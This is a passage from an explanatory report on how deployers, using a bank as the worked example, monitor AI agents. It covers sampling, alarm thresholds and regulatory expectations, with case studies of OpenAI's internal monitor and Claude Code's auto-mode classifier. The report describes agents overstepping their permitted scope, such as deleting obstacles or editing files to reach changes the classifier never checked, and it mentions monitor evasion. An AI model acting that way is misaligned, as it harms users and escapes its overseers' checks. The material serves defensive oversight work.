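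To find out, staff also have to read a random sample of conversations that the check did not flag. Misses are hard to find this way because the check has already flagged most of the harmful conversations. Its 20 misses lie among about 49,400 unflagged conversations, or roughly one in 2,500, so a weekly sample of 1,000 would contain none of them two weeks out of three. If staff find none, they can conclude only that the check misses no more than about 148 a week, and its recall could still be as low as 35%.

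Over 13 weeks, the samples would total 13,000 unflagged conversations and probably contain about five misses. From those five, the bank could estimate that the check misses between 6 and 44 harmful conversations a week, so its recall is between 64% and 93%. The range is still wide, but the estimate comes from live traffic and includes failures that nobody was looking for.

Many checks produce a score as well as a flag, and the bank can use the score to sample more efficiently. Harmful conversations that escape a flag tend to score just below the cut-off. Suppose that 15 of the 20 misses are among the 2,500 highest-scoring unflagged conversations, and five are among the other 46,900 or so. If staff read 500 from each group every week, they find about three misses, compared with 0.4 if they read 1,000 unflagged conversations at random. Over 13 weeks that is about 40 misses instead of five,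 which gives the engineers more examples to learn from.

The estimate of total misses gets only about a quarter more precise, because the five low-scoring cases are still almost impossible to find. They may also be the most important ones, since the check can give low scores to the kinds of failure it can't recognise. The bank should therefore keep reading some low-scoring conversations and compare what it finds with late signals such as missed instalments and complaints.

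One case from the sample can lead the bank to many more if it has kept good records. Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent refused a refund because the account was a joint one. The bank can then search every stored conversation for refused refunds on joint accounts, and repay people whose conversations nobody had read.

A sample can also reveal errors in the software that labels everything else. In its July 2026 review of how firms monitor customer outcomes, the FCA describes a firm whose software put some tax payments in the wrong category and did not always recognise gambling. The firm compared a sample of transaction descriptions with outside reference data and rewrote its categorisation rules, which applied to all its transactions. Accuracy rose by 12.8%.

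### Using a small labelled sample to correct the whole

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method published in 2023, combines machine labels on all the data with human labels on a small random part of it. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimated rate = share flagged in all conversations + (share that people call bad in the sample − share flagged in the sample)

The bracket measures how far off the machine is, using conversations that both the machine and people have labelled. Suppose the bank wants to know how often its agent explains a fee unclearly. A model judge checks all 50,000 conversations and labels 24% of the explanations unclear. Staff then check a random sample of 1,000 conversations and label 19.5% of the explanations unclear, while the judge labelled 23.5% unclear in the same sample. The judge's figure is 4 percentage points too high in the sample, so the bank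 subtracts 4 points from 24% and gets 20%.

The combined estimate can be more precise than one based on the human labels alone. The 1,000 human labels would give the bank an estimate of 19.5%, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. If the judge's labels differ from human labels in about one conversation in 20, adding them reduces the margin to about 1.4 points. The bank would have to label more than 3,000 conversations by hand to get the same margin.

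The method also handles changes in the check's error rate better than the earlier correction, because the bank measures the check's errors on the same week's traffic. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, it rises in the sample too, and the bank subtracts more. This works only if the labelled conversations are a random sample, the same version of the judge reads everything, and the human labels are right. When reviewers miss the same problems as the judge, the bracketed term is close to zero and the error stays in the estimate.

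When harm is rare, however, the simple form can make the estimate less certain. Its uncertainty comes from conversations where the check and the reviewers disagree, while the uncertainty of a purely human sample comes from the harmful conversations. The bank's check makes 519 mistakes a week (499 false alarms and 20 misses), but only 100 conversations are harmful, so the combined estimate is more than twice as uncertain as one from the 1,000 human labels alone. A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the check's labels less weight, but it would help the bank only about as much as labelling another 120 conversations.

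With a much better check that made only ten mistakes a week, 1,000 labels would be as informative as about 10,000 without it. Having people read the flagged conversations has a similar effect, because dismissing the false alarms leaves only the 20 misses as mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations then estimates total harm as precisely as a random sample of about 5,000 from all traffic.

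### How the designs compare

For the bank, with the figures used so far, the options look like this:

| | Random sample of 1,000 | Stratified sample of 1,000 | Check on everything, with nobody reading the flags | Check on everything, with people reading all flags and 1,000 unflagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations found in a week | 2 | 9 | 80, mixed with 499 false alarms | 80 confirmed, plus one miss every two or three weeks |
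| Chance of finding a 1-in-10,000 failure within a week | 10% | 92% if it affects only repayment plans, 8% if it affects only other requests | Almost certain to flag it if the check recognises it | Almost certain if the check recognises it, otherwise a little over 10% |
| Estimate of the harm rate | Unbiased but wide | Unbiased after weighting, and much better for repayment plans | Far too high, and fragile when corrected | Unbiased, with less than half the uncertainty of the random sample |
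| Speed | Days | Days | Seconds to overnight | Overnight for flags, then the time to read them |
| Weekly cost | 83 hours of reading | 83 hours of reading | Computing | 132 hours of reading, plus computing |
| Privacy | People read 2% of conversations | People read 2%, including many about debt | Software analyses every conversation | Software analyses every conversation and people read 3% |

The combined design is best for this bank if it can afford the staff. If it has only 83 hours a week for reading, it could read all 579 flags and about 420 unflagged conversations. It would still find 80 harmful conversations instead of two, but it would take longer to learn how many the check misses. A company with 500 conversations a week can have people read them all.

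Privacy is a stronger argument against full coverage than the table suggests, because a check that scores every conversation for signs of vulnerability also creates a new record of who may be ill, grieving or short of money. The bank could store these scores separately from customer accounts and delete them sooner than the conversations. It would also have to prevent marketing staff from using them.

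### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors 99.9% of the coding traffic from agents that its own staff use, according to *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by one of its researchers. The monitor at that time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, a language model that received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. OpenAI also ran other monitors on each interaction, some of them older models.

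The monitor sorts cases by severity, and the more severe ones go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. IT Brief Australia reports that in five months the system covered tens of millions of interactions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. Moderate alerts averaged about 46 a week, few enough for people to investigate each one properly. The bank's check would produce more than twelve times as many flags from far less traffic, so the bank would also need to rank them, for example by putting possible account takeovers ahead of wrong refunds.

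Less than 0.1% of traffic is unmonitored, and it comes mainly from custom or local setups. Out of tens of millions of interactions, that could still be tens of thousands. They aren't a random sample, and agents may behave unusually in unusual setups. At the bank, the equivalent might be an old version of the app that doesn't send its records to the monitoring system. A coverage figure should therefore come with a description of what it leaves out.

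A monitor with high coverage may still miss many problems. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others they had not. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice. One reader of the researcher's post called matching employee reports a low bar and asked how OpenAI tests the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that the models' written reasoning would currently probably reveal a plan to evade the monitor, and that testing it against such attacks was a high priority.

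OpenAI's checks also ran after the agent had acted, and stopping actions beforehand was still only a possibility. With a 30-minute delay, the bank could still correct most wrong refunds, but a stranger who had taken over an account could empty it in that time.

### Do regulators expect firms to review everything?

Some vendors tell financial firms that the FCA expects them to review every interaction. Aveni, which sells a product that does this, lists "100% interaction review" as an FCA expectation in its guide to the evidence that firms need for AI agents. The guide also says that sampling is not acceptable for overseeing agents. In its article on 2% sampling, however, Aveni accepts that the Consumer Duty does not prohibit sampling, though it argues that reviewing 2% to 5% of interactions is insufficient.

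The FCA's July 2026 review does not require firms to review every interaction. It says that smaller firms can monitor outcomes through "proportionate day-to-day checks of calls, files, complaints or customer feedback", and suggests that they check sample files to see whether a new process has worked. These passages don't address large banks, but the review also praises firms, without limiting this to small ones, for concentrating their monitoring and testing where harm was more likely. One firm that offered high-risk products used an indicator to identify customers whose deposits were high compared with their declared income. Staff then individually reviewed customers above a threshold and closed the accounts of those who were borrowing to trade. This approach is much closer to the combined design than to human review of every interaction.

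Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) also reports that the FCA expects a proportionate approach from firms of all sizes. Financial Institutions News' *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome* covers a separate review of how well customers understand their products, and reports that monitoring and testing should be proportionate to the size and scale of the business.

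The FCA published guidance specifically on AI in October 2026. In a summary carried by LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the guidance as helping firms apply existing rules, and notes the FCA's long-standing position that it will not introduce AI-specific regulation. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny of firms' use of AI and advises firms to compare each use with the guidance's examples of good and poor practice. A bank should include its choice of sample in that comparison.

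In November the FCA set out what it expects of firms that offer agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms must show they understand the controls needed to manage an agent's risks in real time. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing rules cover monitoring customer outcomes and putting problems right. Neither account mentions a requirement to review every interaction. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and technology providers, so its expectations may become more specific.

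Aveni's guide conflates keeping auditable records, stepping in before harm occurs, and reviewing every conversation, which a bank should consider separately. A bank can keep a full record of all 50,000 conversations, and open any of them when a customer complains, without having reviewed them all beforehand. To prevent harm, a refund limit has to apply to every refund, because one that covered only 2% of them would be useless. That is a reason for live checks on risky actions, but it doesn't follow that a person or a system must review every conversation afterwards.

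The guide's statistical argument is also weak. Aveni argues that sampling suits human staff, whose mistakes vary, but not an agent, which is consistent even when it is wrong. But agents also vary between repeated runs of the same task, and sampling works better when they are consistent. If an agent gets every question about one product wrong, and that product accounts for 1% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain about ten of the errors, and almost always at least one.

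Aveni cites an FCA review of 22 large financial advice firms, which found that in fewer than 2% of cases the firm had made no attempt to deliver an annual review. Aveni claims that a firm sampling 2% to 3% of its files would not find this gap. In a firm with 10,000 clients, a 2% sample is 200 files. If the firm had neglected 1.5% of its clients, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A better argument for wider coverage is that the sample would not identify the neglected clients outside it.

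Regulators can still fine firms for monitoring too little. According to Aveni's article on sampling, the FCA fined Standard Life Assurance £30.7 million in 2019, partly because it had not adequately monitored the quality of calls with customers who bought without advice. The company also paid about £25.3 million in redress to more than 15,000 people. The FCA found the controls inadequate but didn't specify what percentage of calls would have been enough.

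In its July review, the FCA criticised a firm that could not consistently explain the basis for its thresholds, including one for the pass rate in file reviews. A sample size needs the same kind of explanation. A bank that reads 1,000 random conversations a week can say it has a 95% chance of finding any failure that affects at least 150 customers that week. It then has to explain why it can accept a lower chance of finding smaller failures, or what else it does to find them.

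## Thresholds for stopping a single action

A live check can score each proposed action for how likely it is to harm the customer, and the bank has to choose the score at which its software stops the action. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to let a harmful action through and how bad it is to stop a harmless one.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, C the cost of stopping a harmless action, and L the loss from letting a harmful one through. Stopping is a mistake only if the action was harmless, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C. Letting the action through is a mistake only if it was harmful, so its average cost is p × L. Stopping is cheaper when:

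p × L > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (C + L) > C, so the rule is:

stop the action if p > C / (C + L)

Suppose stopping a harmless refund costs £5, mostly for a clerk's time. If the agent is about to send £200 to a card that might belong to a stranger, and the bank could not get the money back, the software should stop the refund when the probability of error is above 5/205, or 2.4%. It should therefore stop even a refund that is 97% likely to be fine. If the bank could reverse the error at a total cost of £20, the threshold would be 5/25, or 20%.

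Both costs should include what the customer loses. If a cardholder asks at nine in the evening to move a payment due at midnight, holding the request until morning could cost her a £12 late fee. C is then £17, and the threshold for a £20 error rises to 46%.

The rule leaves out the cost of stopping a harmful action. If a clerk spends £5 on every stopped action, harmful or not, the bank should compare p × L with C, which gives thresholds of 2.5% and 25%. This correction barely changes the threshold when L is much larger than C.

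A more serious assumption is that the score is calibrated, meaning that about 2.4% of actions scored at 2.4% are harmful. Suppose engineers trained a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless refunds, but only one in 500 live refunds is harmful. Even if the scores were calibrated on the training data, a live score of 0.5 would mean only a 0.2% chance of harm, and a score of 0.9 about 1.8%. To apply the 2.4% threshold, the bank would have to stop refunds that score above roughly 0.93. Staff can test calibration by labelling past refunds with scores near the threshold. Among 1,000 refunds with an estimated 2.4% chance of harm, about 24 should be harmful. If staff find 60, the score understates the risk.

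The rule also assumes that someone can value the harm in money. A mark on a credit record might cost one customer £50 and another, who is about to apply for a mortgage, £5,000. With C at £5, the threshold is 9% for the first customer and 0.1% for the second, and the bank may not know which one it is dealing with. The bank can still use the formula in reverse to work out what value a threshold places on the harm. If it stops repayment plans only when the chance of harm exceeds 10%, it is valuing that harm at £45, and the director for customers in arrears can decide whether to endorse that figure.

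### When a fixed rule is better

Some actions can cause such a large loss that the threshold is too low to check in practice. If giving a stranger access to an account costs £50,000, the rule puts the threshold at 0.01%, and the bank would have to label tens of thousands of cases to know whether a score of 0.01% was accurate. Banning the action is much easier. For example, software can refuse to send a reset link to any address that isn't on file. The ban still works if a fraudster rewords a message to lower a classifier's score, because rewording doesn't change which address is on file.

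A spending limit helps by capping L. With a £200 limit, the bank knows the most it can lose on one refund and can calculate a threshold from that amount. The limit should also apply to a customer's total over a month, because ten refunds of £199 would each pass a £200 limit on single refunds.

Fixed rules also block some legitimate requests. A customer who has lost access to her old email account has a good reason to ask for a link to be sent to a new address, but staff will have to help her instead. The bank should therefore ban an action only if it is willing to have staff handle every legitimate request for it.

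In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses a classifier to approve or block its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier weighs most actions against what the user asked for, but it is designed never to approve certain "hard denies", such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

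### False alarms add up over a session

A session is one continuous run of an agent, which for the bank means one conversation. If a check runs on every tool call, each call is another chance for a false alarm. With a false positive rate of f per call and n calls, the share of harmless sessions with at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

A check with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call would interrupt 18% of harmless 50-call sessions. If the bank's conversations had ten calls each, the same check would interrupt 3.9% of the harmless ones, or nearly 2,000 a week. The formula holds only if false alarms are independent. In practice they tend to cluster in unusual sessions, so fewer customers may be affected, but each of them may be interrupted several times.

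The bank could try to fix this by demanding a lower false positive rate per call. The rate would need to be 0.02% to interrupt at most 1% of 50-call sessions, and staff would need about 15,000 harmless calls without a false alarm to confirm it. The required rate would also change with the length of conversations.

### One threshold for the whole session

A better approach is to set the threshold using whole conversations. The bank takes 999 harmless past conversations, runs the check on every tool call in them, and records the highest score in each. It sets the threshold at the tenth highest of these 999 scores. In a new conversation, the software stops the first tool call that scores above the threshold.

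On average, at most 1% of new harmless conversations will then be interrupted. If a new conversation resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 1,000 conversations, old and new. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, a probability of 10 in 1,000. In general, with n past conversations and a limit of ε on the share of harmless conversations interrupted, the threshold goes at position ε × (n + 1) from the top, rounded down. A 1% limit therefore requires at least 99 past conversations.

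The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 conversations the bank might have drawn. For any one set, the true rate usually lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. If the bank uses the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth, it can be about 97% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%, but the check will catch less harm.

This calculation doesn't guarantee that the check catches any particular share of the harm. Random scores would also meet the 1% limit, but they would catch only about 1% of harmful conversations.

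The guarantee also fails if new conversations stop resembling the old ones. Longer conversations tend to have higher maximum scores because they contain more calls, so more of the harmless conversations will cross the threshold. A new prompt or model can shift every score. The bank should recalculate the threshold after such changes and in January, when requests for repayment plans triple.

The interruptions may be very uneven even when the 1% limit holds overall. One per cent of the bank's harmless conversations is 499 a week, and if conversations about debt score higher than others, most of those 499 could be with customers who want a repayment plan. A separate threshold for each permission would prevent this. There are only 500 repayment conversations a week, so collecting 999 harmless ones takes a little over two weeks.

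### How well a single threshold works

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) tested this kind of threshold on language models' output as it appeared. The monitor tracks a running safety score and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed value, calibrated on labelled examples. In one experiment, two models worked through maths problems while a separate model scored each step. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. In two other experiments, safety classifiers scored single replies to harmful requests and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies.

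The single threshold kept false alarms within the chosen limit and was competitive with e-valuator, a more complex method that trains a statistical model for each step. On the maths problems, the single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while e-valuator caught more of them but much later. For a bank, an alarm is far more useful before the money leaves, so catching some errors early could justify missing more of them overall.

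Schirmer and colleagues also found that the quality of the signal limits how well the monitor works. A classifier trained for one of the datasets caught nearly all the harmful replies in it, while Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another. They also tried a signal that takes much less compute, Mistral's own confidence in the words it produced. When false alarms were allowed on about 30% of correct solutions, monitors using the separate scoring model caught over 90% of wrong ones, and monitors using Mistral's confidence caught about half. A bank could not interrupt 30% of harmless conversations, and both signals would catch less if false alarms were limited to 1%.

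The same method can limit misses instead of false alarms. With 99 known harmful conversations, the bank could choose the highest threshold that misses no more than 19 of them, and on average it would miss at most 20% of similar harmful conversations. It would then have to accept the resulting false alarm rate. In Schirmer and colleagues' maths experiment, a low miss rate came with a high false alarm rate.

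### Evidence that builds up over many steps

A threshold on the highest score can miss a session in which every step is only slightly odd. Change detection deals with this by adding up small deviations. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a small network on healthy runs to predict an agent's next step, and measured how far each actual step differed from the prediction. The monitor keeps a running total, known as a CUSUM:

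new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + surprise − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm sounds at 4. One step with a surprise of 2 raises the total from zero to 1.5, and a few normal steps bring it back to zero. But eight steps in a row with a surprise of 1 bring the total to 4, although none would look alarming alone. Dubey set the alarm level from the highest total in each healthy run, much like the bank's calculation with 999 conversations.

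The method caught 40 percentage points more failures than a simpler monitor without a running total when at least nine steps remained after a failure began, but only nine points more when three or fewer remained. The bank's conversation about a late fee has four tool calls, so a running total would add little there, though it could help in longer conversations about debt.

Dubey's results also show what can happen when new sessions differ from old ones. A monitor calibrated on one company's model raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs when it was moved to another company's model, with the same tasks and tools. After recalibration on the new model, it could again tell most failing runs from healthy ones.

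Exact checks did better where they applied. On the same runs, a program that recalculated the agent's stated totals from the tool results caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the program's detection rate to 96%. Dubey wrote these checks after looking at failures in the same data, but they still caught 93% of failures on 120 later runs, with no false alarms. The tasks were simple enough to specify the required calls in a program, which often isn't possible for a conversation about someone's debts.

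Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also accumulate evidence in *Learn then Bet*, but they use past runs to learn what counts as evidence. They started with 5,356 simple conditions that software can check in a log, such as whether a tool had failed or the agent had repeated an action. A search program combined ten of them into seven rules that best separated failed runs from successful ones. At each step, the evidence rises if any rule applies and falls if none does. The monitor intervenes when the evidence reaches 100 times its starting value.

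With their settings, a step where a rule applies raises the evidence by about 6.5%, and any other step cuts it by about 23%. The evidence therefore takes at least 73 steps to reach 100 times its starting value. That threshold may suit a coding agent that runs for hundreds of steps, but a typical bank conversation is too short for it to ever stop anything.

Chen and colleagues used 300 coding tasks, 180 to learn the rules and 120 to test them. The agent, built on the small model Ministral 3 8B, failed 98 of the test tasks without the monitor. The monitor stopped 29 of those 98 runs and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, a false positive rate of 13.6%. Stopping runs early cut the text the model processed by 34%.

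The saving is real, but the experiment is weak evidence that the monitor can recognise failure. Stopping 32 of the 120 runs at random would, on average, stop about 26 failures and 6 successes. The monitor did better, stopping 29 failures and 3 successes, but with so few successful runs the difference could easily be chance. The true false positive rate could be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The experiment also doesn't cover mistakes that hurt a customer, because a failed coding task mostly wastes money.

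### Stricter thresholds for destructive actions

The cost rule implies a lower threshold for actions that could do more damage. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this in software that supervises an agent while it retries a failed task. The software scores how far the agent's current action has drifted in meaning from its goal and from the advice it received after the failure. A score counts as a problem above 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for gathering information, and 0.50 for everything else.

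These scores measure difference in meaning and are not probabilities, so nobody can convert 0.35 into a ratio of costs. Zhao and colleagues also used only one set of values. The cost rule determines only the order of those values.

Much of the design is meant to prevent too many interventions. The software averages recent scores, giving the latest one a weight of 0.3. If the average is 0.3 and the agent takes one exploratory step that scores 0.8, the new average is 0.45, which is below the default threshold but above the one for destructive actions. A language model confirms high-risk cases before the software acts. The software also leaves a minimum gap between interventions, and once the agent has completed the expected corrections, it steps in only to break loops.

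Zhao and colleagues tested live supervision on simulated banking tasks that an agent had already failed. With advice between attempts, the agent completed 39 of 83 tasks within three retries. With live supervision as well, it completed 49. It completed 13 tasks that it had failed with advice alone, but failed three that it had completed with advice alone. On airline tasks, adding supervision led to two new successes and two new failures. Because the agent had already failed every task once, the experiment didn't measure how often supervision would disrupt an agent that was doing well.

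The supervision also examines a tool call only after the tool has run, so it can steer the agent's next action but not prevent the current one. To stop a refund to a stranger's card, the bank would need to run the same comparison before the call reaches the payment software.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented live check in wide use. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it lets tools that only read or search run without a check. It also doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review those later. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, to a classifier.

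The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a single yes or no and has instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reviews the same action, reasoning before it decides. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file could contain planted instructions.

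Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real cases | Attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 artificial cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed, for example by deleting something in its way. The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. This tradeoff seems reasonable for long sessions, because at a false positive rate of 8.5%, almost every session of 50 checked calls would have at least one false alarm, compared with 18% of sessions at a rate of 0.4%.

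The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a bank customer who writes "please sort out my payments" hasn't agreed to a repayment plan that marks her credit record.

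After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. Anthropic's design keeps C small in the cost rule, which justifies stopping actions that are only slightly suspicious. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions, or stops if no user is present.

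The three-in-a-row limit acts as a second threshold, applied to the session instead of the action. If false alarms were independent, about three in a million harmless 50-call sessions would reach it. An agent that keeps retrying the same legitimate command will reach it far more often, because the classifier is likely to repeat its mistake.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most paid plans in August 2026, after tests in which it caught more dangerous commands than people did. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had also tested it with artificial attacks. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

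### An independent test that found 81% missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches of code. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's jobs with similar names. Each request came with a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to change.

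The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something outside the permitted list. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%. The result looks very different from Anthropic's:

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, real use | 52 | 17% | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, all changes | 142 | 81% | 111 | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, changes the classifier saw | 91 | 70% | 69 | 32% |

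Part of the gap comes from actions that never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode allows edits inside the project without classifying them, so it missed all 51 unsafe ones. The bank would have the same problem if it checked every call to its refund tool but let the agent record a refund by editing the account directly.

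Most of the gap remains after excluding those edits, and Ji and colleagues attribute it to differences in the kinds of request tested. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so at least one person had recognised each as wrong. In the stress test, permitted and forbidden targets had almost the same names, and the classifier could not see the tool results needed to distinguish them. Both miss rates can be correct, but Ji and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. The bank should measure its own check separately on clear and ambiguous requests, because a combined rate would depend on the mix of requests in the test.

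The same data show that being stricter when the stakes are higher can block far more harmless work for only a modest improvement in catching unsafe changes. For low-impact systems, auto mode missed 88% of unsafe changes and blocked 9% of harmless ones. For high-impact systems, it missed 75% and blocked 35%. This happened because the classifier was poor at telling unsafe changes from harmless ones, which moving a threshold cannot fix.

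### Telling the check what the agent may do

Missing information seems to explain most of these errors. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November run of the same 128 requests on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 80% and OpenAI Codex's missed 93%. None of the three checks blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

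For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the user's request nor the tool outputs contained the rule that forbade them. Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, giving the permitted owner, system and type of object, and had the checks judge the same actions again. The miss rate fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the rate of wrongly blocked actions fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. The added statement reduced both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

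Using a stronger model as the checker did not make the checks more reliable. Codex missed 82 of the 84 forbidden actions with the stronger model, up from 77 with its usual one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give any verdict at the second stage, which the software treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

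A clear rule must also be binding. The Codex check rates how well the user's request authorises an action and how risky the action is. With the added statement, it rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the risk seemed limited or the action was reversible. The cost rule would have the same flaw if the bank applied it to actions it had meant to ban. The software should check the bans first and score only the actions that pass.

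These results are probably better than a bank would get. The added statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a bank's written rules will have gaps. Also, all the forbidden actions came from ordinary requests, with no attacker involved.

Some of the remaining errors came from checks that lacked information about what the agent was acting on. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. In a test with nine models, giving the check those results reduced misses on job cancellations from 60% to 4%, once the rules were explicit. Anthropic removes tool results to keep out planted instructions, but removing them can also cause misses. A bank can avoid most of this problem by having software look up the card's owner in the bank's records and pass only that fact to the check, along with the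 rule that refunds may go only to a card in the customer's name.

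## Thresholds for failure rates across many interactions

Some faults, such as wrongly refused refunds, are visible only when counted across many conversations. The bank has to decide in advance how high the count may go before someone steps in.

### Tolerances and control limits

A tolerance is the most harm a deployer will accept. The bank might set its tolerance at 0.4% of conversations, or 200 customers a week, based on a judgement about what customers should have to bear. A control limit is the point beyond which chance no longer plausibly explains a change in a measure. The deployer sets it using data on how much the measure varies when the agent is working normally.

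An agent that has always harmed 0.5% of customers breaches the tolerance every week but will rarely cross a control limit based on its own history. If another agent's rate rises from 0.05% to 0.15%, it stays well within the tolerance, but something has probably broken. The bank can use the control limit as a warning level that starts an investigation, and suspend a permission at a stop level based on the tolerance.

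The bank can only estimate the true rate. Suppose it suspends repayment plans whenever a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains at least four harmful ones, an estimated rate of 0.4%. An agent working normally at 0.2% would trigger that rule in 14% of weeks. If the bank instead waits until it is 95% confident that the rate is above 0.4%, staff have to find at least nine harmful conversations, and an agent with a true rate of 0.6% would fail to trigger the rule in 85% of weeks. No threshold fixes this, because 1,000 conversations are too few to measure such a rare event precisely.

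### From a measure to an alarm level

The bank first chooses a measure, such as the number of harmful conversations that staff find in the weekly sample. The baseline is two. It then decides what worsening matters to customers, for example a doubling of harm to 0.4%, which would hurt another 100 people a week. Finally it compares how often each possible level would raise a false alarm with how long a doubling would go unnoticed:

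| Alarm if staff find at least | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after harm doubles | Extra customers harmed during the wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks | 270 |
| 6 | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 470 |
| 7 | 4 years | 9 weeks | 900 |

After the doubling, the sample contains four harmful conversations on average, and seven or more in only 11% of weeks. The average wait for an alarm is therefore about nine weeks (1/0.11), and about one time in ten, the alarm would still not have gone off after 20 weeks.

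The right row depends on what the alarm triggers. If an alarm leads to an afternoon of extra reading, a false one every 19 weeks is acceptable, so five is a sensible warning level. If an alarm prevents 500 people a week from getting a repayment plan from the agent, the bank will want fewer false alarms or a better measure.

The wait also starts only once the harm is visible. If the bank measures second missed instalments, it has to add about eight weeks to any figure in the table.

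Some popular measures work poorly on small samples. The population stability index compares a histogram of new data with a histogram of reference data. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. At the usual industry threshold, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two with 200. The bank sets up about 70 repayment plans a day, so an index of those customers' incomes would probably raise an alarm almost daily. Even a correct alarm would show only that incomes had changed, which may have nothing to do with harm.

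### Why reviewed flags give faster warnings

The bank's check on all 50,000 conversations produces 579 flags in a normal week. The standard deviation of a count like this is roughly its square root, here 24. Control limits are usually set three standard deviations from the baseline, which puts the upper limit at about 651. If harm doubles, the check raises 160 correct flags and 498 false ones, for a total of 658, so the count crosses the limit in about 60% of weeks.

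Having people read the flagged conversations works much better. Staff confirm 80 harmful conversations in a normal week, with a standard deviation of about nine, so the limit is 107. If the number of harmful conversations doubled, staff would confirm about 160.

| Weekly measure | Baseline | Alarm above | Chance of an alarm each week if harm doubles | If harm rises by half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
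| Harmful conversations in a sample of 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 11% | 3% |
| All flags | 579 | 651 | 60% | 9% |
| Flags that staff confirm | 80 | 107 | Over 99% | 87% |

Doubling the harm adds about 80 flags whether or not anyone reads them, but the increase is easier to detect among confirmed flags, because the 499 false alarms vary randomly from week to week and contain no information about harm. An increase of 80 is a little over three standard deviations in the count of all flags and nine in the count of confirmed flags.

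A rise in the check's false positive rate from 1% to 1.16% would also produce 658 flags, and reading the flags rules this out.

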